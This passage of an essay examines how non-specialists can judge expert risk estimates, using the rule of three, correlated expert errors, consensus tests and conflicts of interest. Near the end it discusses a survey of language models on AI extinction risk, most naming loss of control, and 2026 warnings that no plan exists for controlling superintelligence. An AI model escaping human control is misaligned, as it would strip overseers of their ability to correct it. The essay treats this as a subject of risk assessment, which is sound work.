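Rare disasters raise a different problem, because even perfect records may contain no failures to learn from. Suppose a machine has run *n* times without failing, and that each run has the same unknown chance *p* of failure, whatever happened on the others. The probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability at 5 percent:

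(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if something has run *n* times without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3 percent. The Space Shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster were compatible with a failure rate of about one in eight, and 50 years without a disaster is compatible with a risk of nearly 6 percent a year.

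The same rule applies to hours of operation. Suppose testers want to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, roughly the standard aviation regulators set for failures that would destroy an airliner. They would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, the test would still take 340 years. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

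Even if a program always responds the same way to the same inputs, it has a failure rate because the inputs vary. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, concludes that testers cannot measure rates as low as safety-critical software requires, because this would take far too much testing. The same is true of reliability growth models, which project how reliable a program will become as programmers find and fix its faults.

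Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system still works if one version fails. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours, and testers can check each version in 300,000 hours. But this calculation assumes independence. To show by experiment that the versions almost never fail together, testers would have to run the pair for as long as any other system with the same reliability target. Butler and Finelli also pointed to experiments in which separately written versions had failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such software may still be safe, but confidence in it has to rest on something besides a record without failures.

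The rule of three also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every year. Human extinction poses a further difficulty, because anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low.

### What can stand in for a track record

**Near misses** happen more often than disasters, so people can learn from them. Suppose aircraft come dangerously close to each other ten times a year over some region, and one encounter in a thousand ends in a collision. Controllers should then expect one collision a century. They can count the encounters, but they can only guess the collision rate unless there have been enough collisions to measure it. Near misses are therefore better evidence that a danger is real than of how likely a disaster is. People can also misread near misses as proof that the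 safeguards work.

**Component tests** are possible even when engineers can't test the whole system. They can run a valve to failure a thousand times, but not a power station. These tests give good failure rates for the parts under test conditions. To estimate how often the whole system will fail, engineers must also know how the parts fail together, since a single flood can disable both the main pump and its backup. Engineers who rely on component tests can also miss accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact in a way nobody intended.

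**Tested theory** can support predictions much further ahead, as it does for the eclipse of 2130. It is most trustworthy when the new case resembles cases where it has already passed tests. Any risk figure based on theory must also allow for model error, the chance that the reasoning behind the figure is mistaken. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about one in a million. This is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

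**Short-term forecasts** on related subjects can show whether someone is a good forecaster. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of possible events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. Tetlock, who is best known for showing how badly experts forecast, ran the winning team with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, and their work helped to show that some people forecast well. Atanasov (2023) reviews measures that help organisers identify good forecasters, but the evidence is correlational, so it does not show how to make someone a better forecaster.

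Success over months does not guarantee success over decades. The Weather Channel's forecasts had almost no skill a week ahead. The tournament's organisers also chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 percent, so a high score is little evidence that someone can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. By the rule of three, confirming that events rated at one in a thousand are that rare would take about 3,000 such forecasts, with none of the events happening. AI researchers can build up a record of forecasting what AI will do next year, but for the same reasons, a good record would not guarantee that their estimates of extinction risk are accurate.

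When an expert gives a figure for a disaster that has never happened, a novice can ask which of these substitutes it rests on. If it rests on none of them, the figure is the expert's opinion, however precise it looks.

### Reading a track record from outside

A novice may be unable to tell whether an expert's past claims were right, at least until they become checkable in the way Goldman described. Goldman also argued that luck is a poor explanation for repeated success when there are many ways to be wrong. A doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, for example, and a spacecraft sent to the moon could have missed it in countless ways.

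This defence is weaker when people are predicting which of a few outcomes will happen. If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 31 will get all five right. A novice who hears only from those 31 will think she has found experts. Bad records can mislead too, since an able scientist who works only on the hardest questions may be wrong more often than a mediocre colleague.

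One remedy is to ask every expert the same test questions. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method in which analysts ask experts about quantities from their own field whose true values the analysts know or will learn, then give more weight to the experts who do well. This produces a small track record on demand, and a novice can use the scores without understanding the questions. The method works only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one, which nobody can check if the real question is about something unprecedented.

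Huang argues in *Track Records* that even complete and accurate records can mislead people. In her computer simulation, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once a round, and some interpret the results more accurately than others. They can all see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In another, they also move towards the views of those with the best records.

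In Huang's model, scientists who learned from the best performers agreed more closely than those who worked alone, but they were less accurate and worse at recognising who among them was most accurate. Some scientists had good early records through luck, and the others moved towards their views. Once everyone believed nearly the same thing, their records did little to distinguish them. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait 50 rounds before consulting anyone, and improved less when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Huang cautions that extrapolating from so simple a model to real science is difficult, but the model does give novices a reason to prefer long records to brilliant early ones, and to ask how a group of experts came to agree.

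## Working out how much agreement proves

Experts may agree because each independently found the same answer, or because most took it from someone else. A novice usually sees only how many agree. Basic probability theory shows how differently she should weigh their agreement in the two cases.

The best argument for counting how many experts agree is a theorem from 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It applies when each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their chances of being right are independent. As Dellsén explains in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, the majority of such a group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

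If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single judge. With 101 such judges, the same calculation gives about 98 percent.

Under the same theorem, a majority is less reliable than its individual members when each of them does worse than chance. If each of the 101 judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. A novice therefore needs some reason to think that the experts do better than chance before she counts their number as evidence. She also needs to know whether they reach their judgments independently. Experts rarely do, since they read the same textbooks, use the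 same instruments and talk to one another.

### When experts share their errors

Suppose *n* engineers each estimate how much weight a bridge can bear. Averaging their estimates cancels out some of the error, because some estimates are too high and others too low. It cancels less if the engineers tend to err in the same direction, perhaps because they all took the strength of the steel from the same faulty handbook. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when one engineer's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 when all the errors are identical.

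If the average squared error of a single estimate is σ², the average of all *n* estimates has an expected squared error of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent engineers, *r* is 0 and this shrinks to σ²/*n*. To find how many independent engineers would do as well as the real group, call their number *m* and set σ²/*m* equal to the expression above. This gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

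which is the effective number of opinions. For 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, it is 100/30.7, or about three. The table gives the effective number for groups of different sizes.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the group. Ten independent experts provide slightly more evidence than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.1. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes on yes-or-no questions. Extra experts soon stop helping in those votes too if they share their errors.

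A novice can seldom find out what *r* is, because measuring how experts' errors correlate requires a track record of estimates that can be checked against the right answers. The spread of the estimates is no substitute, because shared errors also bring estimates closer together. At a correlation of 0.9, the typical spread is less than a third of what it would be if the same experts erred independently. Close agreement may therefore mean that the experts are accurate or that they are all making the same mistake.

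### Goldman and Coady on followers

For yes-or-no questions, a likelihood ratio measures how much each opinion adds. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a doctor calls 80 percent of harmless lumps harmless, but also 20 percent of dangerous ones. When she calls a lump harmless, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A patient who started with even odds should now put the odds that the lump is harmless at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If an equally good doctor examines the lump independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

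Suppose the second doctor repeats whatever the first one says. He would agree whether the lump was harmless or not, so his likelihood ratio is 1/1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. This is the reasoning behind Goldman's claim that a guru's followers add no evidence. The same applies to the colleague who agrees with the guru 80 percent of the time regardless of the truth, since 0.8/0.8 is also 1.

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. The opinions of three independent doctors have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, while the opinions of one doctor and 99 followers still have a ratio of 4. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

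For Goldman, a second expert's agreement can count without full independence if she might have noticed a mistake that the first expert missed, for instance because she listened to his reasons and looked for objections. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but checks it first and has a 50 percent chance of catching any error. If the second doctor checked the first one's report equally well, he would always agree with a correct diagnosis and would agree with half of the mistaken ones. His ratio would be 1/0.5, or 2, and his agreement would raise the patient's odds to 8 to 1, which is less than a fresh examination would raise them but more than if he had simply repeated the first diagnosis.

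Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, thinks that Goldman still gives too little weight to the number of experts who hold a view. He argues that opinions sometimes add evidence even when they aren't independent, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. He offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

Barnett discusses a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that shows how a copied opinion might count. This time Chad doesn't check Beth's answer, but he does check Beth. Suppose an onlooker thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good student, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her answer alone then has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Chad looks up her past marks. He copies her 90 percent of the time if she is good and 30 percent of the time if she is a guesser, and otherwise leaves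 the question blank. When the onlooker sees the same answer on both papers, the ratio for the two together is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.48/0.12 = 4

For an onlooker who started from even odds, seeing Chad copy Beth's answer raises confidence from 70 to 80 percent, although Chad never looked at the problem. Barnett points out that the increase comes from learning that Chad trusts Beth, so an onlooker who already knew this would learn nothing more from the copied answer.

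There is also a limit to how much followers' agreement can prove. A thousand students who looked up Beth's marks could at most convince the onlooker that she was a good student, which would raise the ratio to 9. So followers' agreement can count, as Coady maintains, but only as evidence that their leader is reliable. Much scientific agreement is probably of this kind, since few members of a large field have checked claims outside their own speciality.

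Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. For example, 101 doctors might announce their diagnoses in turn, each with private evidence that points the right way 60 percent of the time. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two signs outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same. If the first two disagree, their diagnoses cancel out and the next two start again. Each pair agrees on the right answer 36 percent of the time and on the wrong one 16 percent of the time, so the cascade is wrong in 16 out of 52 cases, or about 31 percent, even though every doctor behaves sensibly. If all 101 reported only their own evidence, the majority would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

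### Experts who think for themselves

Dellsén proposes that experts separate what they believe from what they report as experts. A doctor who gives a second opinion can ignore the first diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she privately thinks her colleague is probably right. The patient then gets two pieces of evidence. Dellsén would still let experts learn from one another's data and arguments, as long as they don't simply adopt one another's verdicts. He accepts that this may make agreement rarer or slower, and that in some cases the delay could do more harm than good.

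Dellsén also tries to prove that agreement is more reliable when experts think for themselves. He compares two groups whose individual members are equally likely to accept a claim. In one group, members influence one another more, so the whole group agrees more often. He assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim, so all of the extra agreements must be on false ones.

Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that the case for independence depends entirely on that assumption. Suppose each group considers 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The independent group agrees on 60 true claims and 5 false ones, so 92 percent of its agreements are right. The other group reaches 80 agreements. On Dellsén's assumption, 60 of these are true and 20 false, so 75 percent are right. But if members had persuaded one another only of true claims, 75 would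 be true and 5 false, and 94 percent would be right. The mathematics alone cannot show which assumption is more realistic.

Wright still values independence, because groups that examine a claim from more viewpoints are less likely to accept it by mistake. If one expert, Iris, accepts a claim because another, Jill, vouches for it, the group doesn't use anything Iris knows that might count against it. Discussion can also help, since Iris and Jill may together be able to rule out an alternative that neither could rule out alone.

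On this account, thinking for oneself is of little use if everyone thinks alike. Wright compares asking ten identical experts to checking the same evidence ten times. Asked how a policy will affect long-term unemployment, three macroeconomists from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, will probably notice fewer mistakes than one of them working with an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist.

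Barnett gives a more extreme example. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one woman, Dawn, judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male, an onlooker should consider the two sexes equally likely. Even if the millions have never met, anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree, so their agreement is no more evidence than one person's judgment by that method.

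However, experts can agree predictably just because they are competent. Two experts who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time. Barnett therefore defines independence given the truth. If we already know the chicken is male, and learning one expert's answer still helps us predict the other's, the experts have something in common besides their competence.

### Miller's three conditions

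In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller doubts that novices should look for experts who reached their views separately. Large teams often do better than isolated individuals because they divide the work and rely on one another's results, as the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example did. Miller proposes asking instead what best explains an agreement. The experts may know the answer, but they may also agree because of luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front. Three conditions make knowledge the best explanation, and a consensus can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

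**Shared standards.** The experts must mean the same thing by the claim and accept the same kinds of evidence for it. Miller's example of a failure is the document that delegates adopted at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one study he cites, they could agree on it because terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" could be read in different ways.

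**Several lines of evidence.** Evidence of different types must seem to support the claim, and the experts must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. An error in one technique is then unlikely to explain the whole result. Miller says "seem" because scientists can combine different types of evidence in several ways, which can give different answers.

**Social diversity.** The experts should also differ in background, employer and other ways that might affect their judgement. If several types of study all found passive smoking harmless, their variety would be reassuring until it emerged that tobacco companies had paid for all of them. Miller compares diversity to randomisation in a medical trial, which protects against unforeseen biases as well as obvious ones.

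The consensus that HIV causes AIDS meets all three conditions well. Researchers agree on how to test for the virus and diagnose the disease. Virologists found the virus in patients, epidemiologists found that people who had received infected blood developed AIDS, and drugs that block the virus keep patients healthy. People in universities, hospitals, companies and health agencies all over the world accept this conclusion. A few scientists, including Duesberg, have rejected it, but Miller argues that agreement this wide is still a consensus.

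The belief that excess acid causes stomach ulcers did worse. According to Miller, it dominated medicine for about 30 years from the mid-1950s, although some researchers blamed bacteria. An influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist had seemed to refute the bacterial theory. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies profited from selling antacids. In 1984, Barry Marshall challenged the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and then curing himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

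Different groups had their own reasons to favour the acid theory, so even a fairly mixed group of experts could agree on it and be wrong. The consensus fell short of Miller's second condition because experts sustained it partly by dismissing evidence against it. This is easier to see now than in 1970, when a patient would have found physiologists and stomach specialists in agreement and might well have concluded that all three conditions were met. Her best clue would have been that much of the case against bacteria seemed to depend on a single paper. Miller's conditions are probably more useful for spotting a weak consensus than for confirming a strong one.

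### Vickers's 95 percent threshold

The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a simpler test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He thinks people can safely treat a scientific claim as permanent knowledge if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, provided their community is large, international and diverse. The diversity requirement is meant to exclude groups of followers.

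A novice can reasonably accept a consensus that includes some dissent. Miller imagines 100 people who are each 95 percent likely to believe a claim. All 100 will believe it less than 1 percent of the time, but more than 90 will believe it about 97 percent of the time. A novice who waited for unanimity would therefore rarely find it, even on questions that scientists have settled.

One objection is that the percentage depends on who counts as a relevant scientist. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon describes how the historian Naomi Oreskes used peer-reviewed publications to show that climate scientists agree about human-caused warming. People who publicly disputed it had not contributed to that literature. This is a reasonable way to exclude physicists and chemists who have never studied the climate. But the same method would inflate the percentage in a field whose journals reject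 sound work by critics, because it would not count those critics. Solomon advises laypeople to look at how experts reached a consensus, since their agreement adds to the evidence but does not amount to certainty.

The percentage of experts who agree also doesn't show whether their errors are correlated. The diversity condition is meant to address this, but there is no obvious way to measure diversity, so two people could apply Vickers's test to the same field and reach different conclusions. The ulcer case is also a problem for the test, although nobody asked stomach specialists in 1970 whether the acid theory was an established fact, and many might have hesitated to say so.

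Agreement among 95 percent of experts is a sensible test of when to stop doubting a claim. Its main drawback for someone worried about a danger is that it often comes late. Early warnings about real dangers usually come from a minority, so the same threshold would be a bad test of when to start taking a warning seriously.

### The agreement of 241 language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from much of the same text, so they are a good test of what agreement can show when sources are not independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

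The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the answers of the middle 90 percent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. The models' answers also mostly agreed on the cause, with 88 percent naming loss of control over AI rather than misuse, competition or accidents within organisations.

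If the models were independent experts, the typical error of their average would be 4.6 divided by the square root of 241, or about 0.3 percentage points. But that calculation only shows how precisely Kauk measured what models answer. If the models' errors correlated at 0.9, for example, the 241 models would count for about 1.1 independent opinions. Nobody can measure the correlation, because nobody knows the right answer.

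Kauk writes that the models' answers are not independent judgements. He thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by further training to make models behave as intended. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 percent of their explanations. The survey question and its published results may also have been in their training data. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans.

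Suppose the true risk is either 1 percent or 30 percent, and people would have written much the same things about AI in either case. Models trained on those writings would answer "about 10 percent" in both cases, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and their answers would be no evidence about which risk is the true one. At best, the models pass on whatever evidence the writings contained, and a novice who has already considered the writings should not count it again. For the same reason, answers from five chatbots should not be counted as five independent opinions.

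Kauk found two patterns that he thinks go beyond averaging. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates: a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the cheap end to 13.2 percent at the expensive end. Longer reasoning barely changed models' estimates but raised the top of their ranges. If models are starting to understand their own abilities, capable models' estimates could be better grounded than this account suggests. Kauk says his results are consistent with that possibility but do not show it, and price is an imperfect measure of capability.

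Newer models also agreed more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. The newer models might be converging on the truth, but they might also share more training data or be trained by similar methods. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. If they did, that would be some evidence that the models were not just repeating the published ones. He used only one prompt, in English, so different wording might produce a different figure.

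### What to look for in a consensus

A non-specialist can often find out what methods the experts used, even if she can't judge how well they used them. She can then ask whether one mistake could explain all their agreement. Suppose toxicologists find that a chemical causes tumours in rats, and epidemiologists find more cancer among workers who handled it. The first result might not apply to humans, and the second might be due to smoking, but it would take two unrelated mistakes for both to mislead. Twenty studies of the same workers' health records would be much weaker evidence, because a single fault in the records could make them all wrong.

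**How the experts treated dissent** is often on public record. A novice can see whether critics were able to publish and whether the majority answered their specific points. She may learn less from a unanimous report than from a divided one. Norwegian and Swedish expert commissions usually publish a single agreed position, and Wright notes that this can put pressure on members to give way. Miller recounts that in 1956 leading American geneticists deliberately hid major disagreements about safe doses when they published an agreed report on atomic radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they believed the public could not cope with uncertainty. Outsiders get much better evidence when committee members write down their own answers before they meet and publish them afterwards.

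Dissent that continues after the majority has answered it is no reason to reject a consensus, as the HIV example shows. A consensus is more worrying when the majority has never replied to the dissenters, or when nobody in the field could disagree without losing their job.

Finally, a novice should check **exactly what the experts agree on**. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still use the same equations, so Miller limits their consensus to what the equations predict. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but not on every forecast of sea level in 2100. In Field's survey, most AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but people can agree on that and still disagree greatly about how likely a catastrophe is.

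News reports often blur such distinctions. In *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, Mayo-Wilson (2013) used a mathematical model to test simple rules such as believing whatever most experts appear to believe. Scientists in the model can share data within their own speciality but only conclusions with outsiders. The rules' reliability depended strongly on how often people misreported one another and how much specialists talked to those outside their field. A novice who has only read that "scientists agree" should therefore look up the statement the scientists signed or the survey question they answered.

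## Checking what experts gain or lose by their answer

Companies that sold antacids had a financial reason to favor the acid theory of ulcers, whether or not it was true. Even without being able to test the theory, a patient in 1970 could have noticed that these companies made money from treatments based on it.

### Anderson's criteria for honesty and responsibility

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that people can judge whether scientists are trustworthy even if they cannot judge the science. They need to assess scientists' honesty and responsibility as well as their expertise. Honesty includes not misleading people by reporting only some of one's beliefs, and responsibility means answering objections from others who know the subject.

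On her account, four things count against an expert's honesty: a conflict of interest, past misconduct such as plagiarism or faked data, misleading use of evidence, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Four more count against an expert's responsibility. The first is avoiding peer review, for instance by refusing to share data or by going to the press first. The second is repeating claims that others have publicly refuted, without replying to the refutation. The last two are promoting theories in other fields that the public knows to be baseless, and choosing to work with people who do.

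Anderson illustrates the repeated claim with an argument about evolution. A denialist says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denialist repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denialist hasn't answered. Objecting that two of the animals were reptiles would have been wrong, but it would at least have been the right kind of reply.

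She claims that anyone with a high school education and web access can apply these criteria, and she tried them on climate change using Wikipedia and the first results of a Google search. One prominent sceptical website disclosed that it was funded by a think-tank that promotes business interests. A petition against the consensus had 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 signatories claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of these, it found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign.

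Anderson herself raises the objection that people who can apply the criteria often don't. She cites experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people judged highly qualified authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When an author with equally strong credentials called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent.

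Anderson concludes that citizens are able to make these checks but that social conditions discourage them from doing so. This probably understates the problem for a novice working alone, who is likely to look for conflicts of interest mainly in experts whose answers she dislikes. A partial remedy is to write down what an expert stands to gain before finding out what the expert thinks. Climate change was also an easy test, since it has a large peer-reviewed literature. Much of the argument about AI takes place on social media and company websites, where a rule against going to the press before peer review would disqualify people on every side.

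### What sponsorship does to drug studies

Medicine has unusually good measurements of the effects of conflicts of interest. Lundh and colleagues' 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers and used risk ratios to compare drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that something happened 27 percent more often in sponsored studies, for example in about 64 studies out of 100 instead of 50.

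| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored to other | 95 percent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

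The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might have made harm results look better, worse or no different. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues found no difference on other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. A reader who looked only at the quality of the methods would therefore have missed the bias.

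According to *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017), sponsors might also influence how researchers frame the question, analyse the data and describe the conclusions. A company can run an otherwise sound trial and still get a result that favours its new drug if it tests the drug against too low a dose of an old one.

Some of the difference may have a more innocent explanation, which is that companies mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. But this would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias "definitive", but the review rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

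### How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

A company can also pay to make a risk seem uncertain. In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to pay for research into smoking and health.

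Some independent scientists still had honest doubts at that point. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, the evidence was very strong, yet the companies went on calling the question open for decades. They funded scientists to study other possible causes of cancer and publicised the few experts who disagreed. Smokers who thought the experts were divided had a reason to keep smoking, so the companies did not need to prove that cigarettes were safe. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo.

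News reporting can help such a campaign. Anderson describes how journalists trying to be balanced quote a dissenter beside a scientist, which makes a small minority look like half the field. In one study she cites, nearly 60 percent of articles on climate change in two leading American newspapers suggested uncertainty about its existence or causes, compared with 9 percent in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland.

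The cigarette companies would have questioned the evidence whether or not smoking caused cancer, so smokers could learn nothing from their doubts about whether it did. But smokers often heard these doubts from scientists who seemed independent. A non-specialist who hears that experts are divided can check who pays the minority, and whether its members publish their own evidence or only criticise other people's.

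### Testimony with and against an interest

A novice can apply this reasoning by first working out which answer would benefit the expert, then checking whether the expert gave that answer or the opposite one. She can calculate how much the difference matters with Bayes' rule, the formula behind the earlier likelihood-ratio calculations.

Suppose a novice thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If an expert is twice as likely to issue a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the warning raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If the expert is equally likely to warn either way, the warning gives no information about the danger, and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

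The next table applies the rule to three experts with different interests. The figures are invented, and the novice starts from 10 percent each time.

| The expert's interest | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Novice's estimate after a warning | Novice's estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
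| Loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7% |

A warning from an expert who gains by giving it hardly changes the estimate of the risk, while the same warning from one who loses by it raises the estimate to more than half. Calm from an expert who profits from alarm is more reassuring than calm from one whose employer wants it.

How much to discount experts' favourable conclusions for a bias depends not just on its overall size but on how much it affects them when the favourable answer is false. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies favour 60 percent of those that do and 20 percent of those that don't. A favourable conclusion is then three times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't. If sponsorship makes favourable conclusions 1.34 times as common for both kinds of drug, that ratio is still 3. But if the same overall increase comes entirely from drugs that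 don't work, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The Cochrane figures don't separate these two cases.

When experts speak against their own interest, that is also better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. Suppose a novice becomes certain that a group of worried researchers mean what they say. If such people would be worried 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and her estimate that the danger is real rises from 10 to 14 percent. To raise it further, she needs evidence that their worry depends more strongly on whether the danger is real, which their willingness to make a sacrifice doesn't provide.

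### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 110 million views. The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers try "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private.

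Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic staff must stay six months before they can keep their shares, and he left after four. He therefore had no Anthropic shares that would gain value if he made its technology sound powerful. He still had equity in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments slowed AI development. His financial interests mostly gave him reason not to issue the warning, although a warning can also bring fame and the respect of like-minded people.

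His job made him a good witness to what his colleagues said in private, but not an authority on whether they were right, which depends on many things that a pretraining researcher doesn't study. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would have to cut corners later. The admission that he had seen no compromise weakened his own case, so it is easy to believe, and readers who took his resignation as proof of a hidden safety failure misunderstood it. But he had also written that neither company was acting responsibly, so he presumably considers the race itself irresponsible.

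Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw the post as a blunder or fear marketing because it appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

Hubinger's interests are mixed. His team's work matters more if AI is dangerous, which pushes his estimate up, but a frightened public or a strict regulator could hurt his employer. He also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control. Anthropic, which is about to sell shares, has little to gain from that admission, and Hubinger, who heads the team responsible for such a plan, should know whether one exists. A non-specialist therefore has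 better grounds for believing this statement than for adopting his 10 percent estimate.

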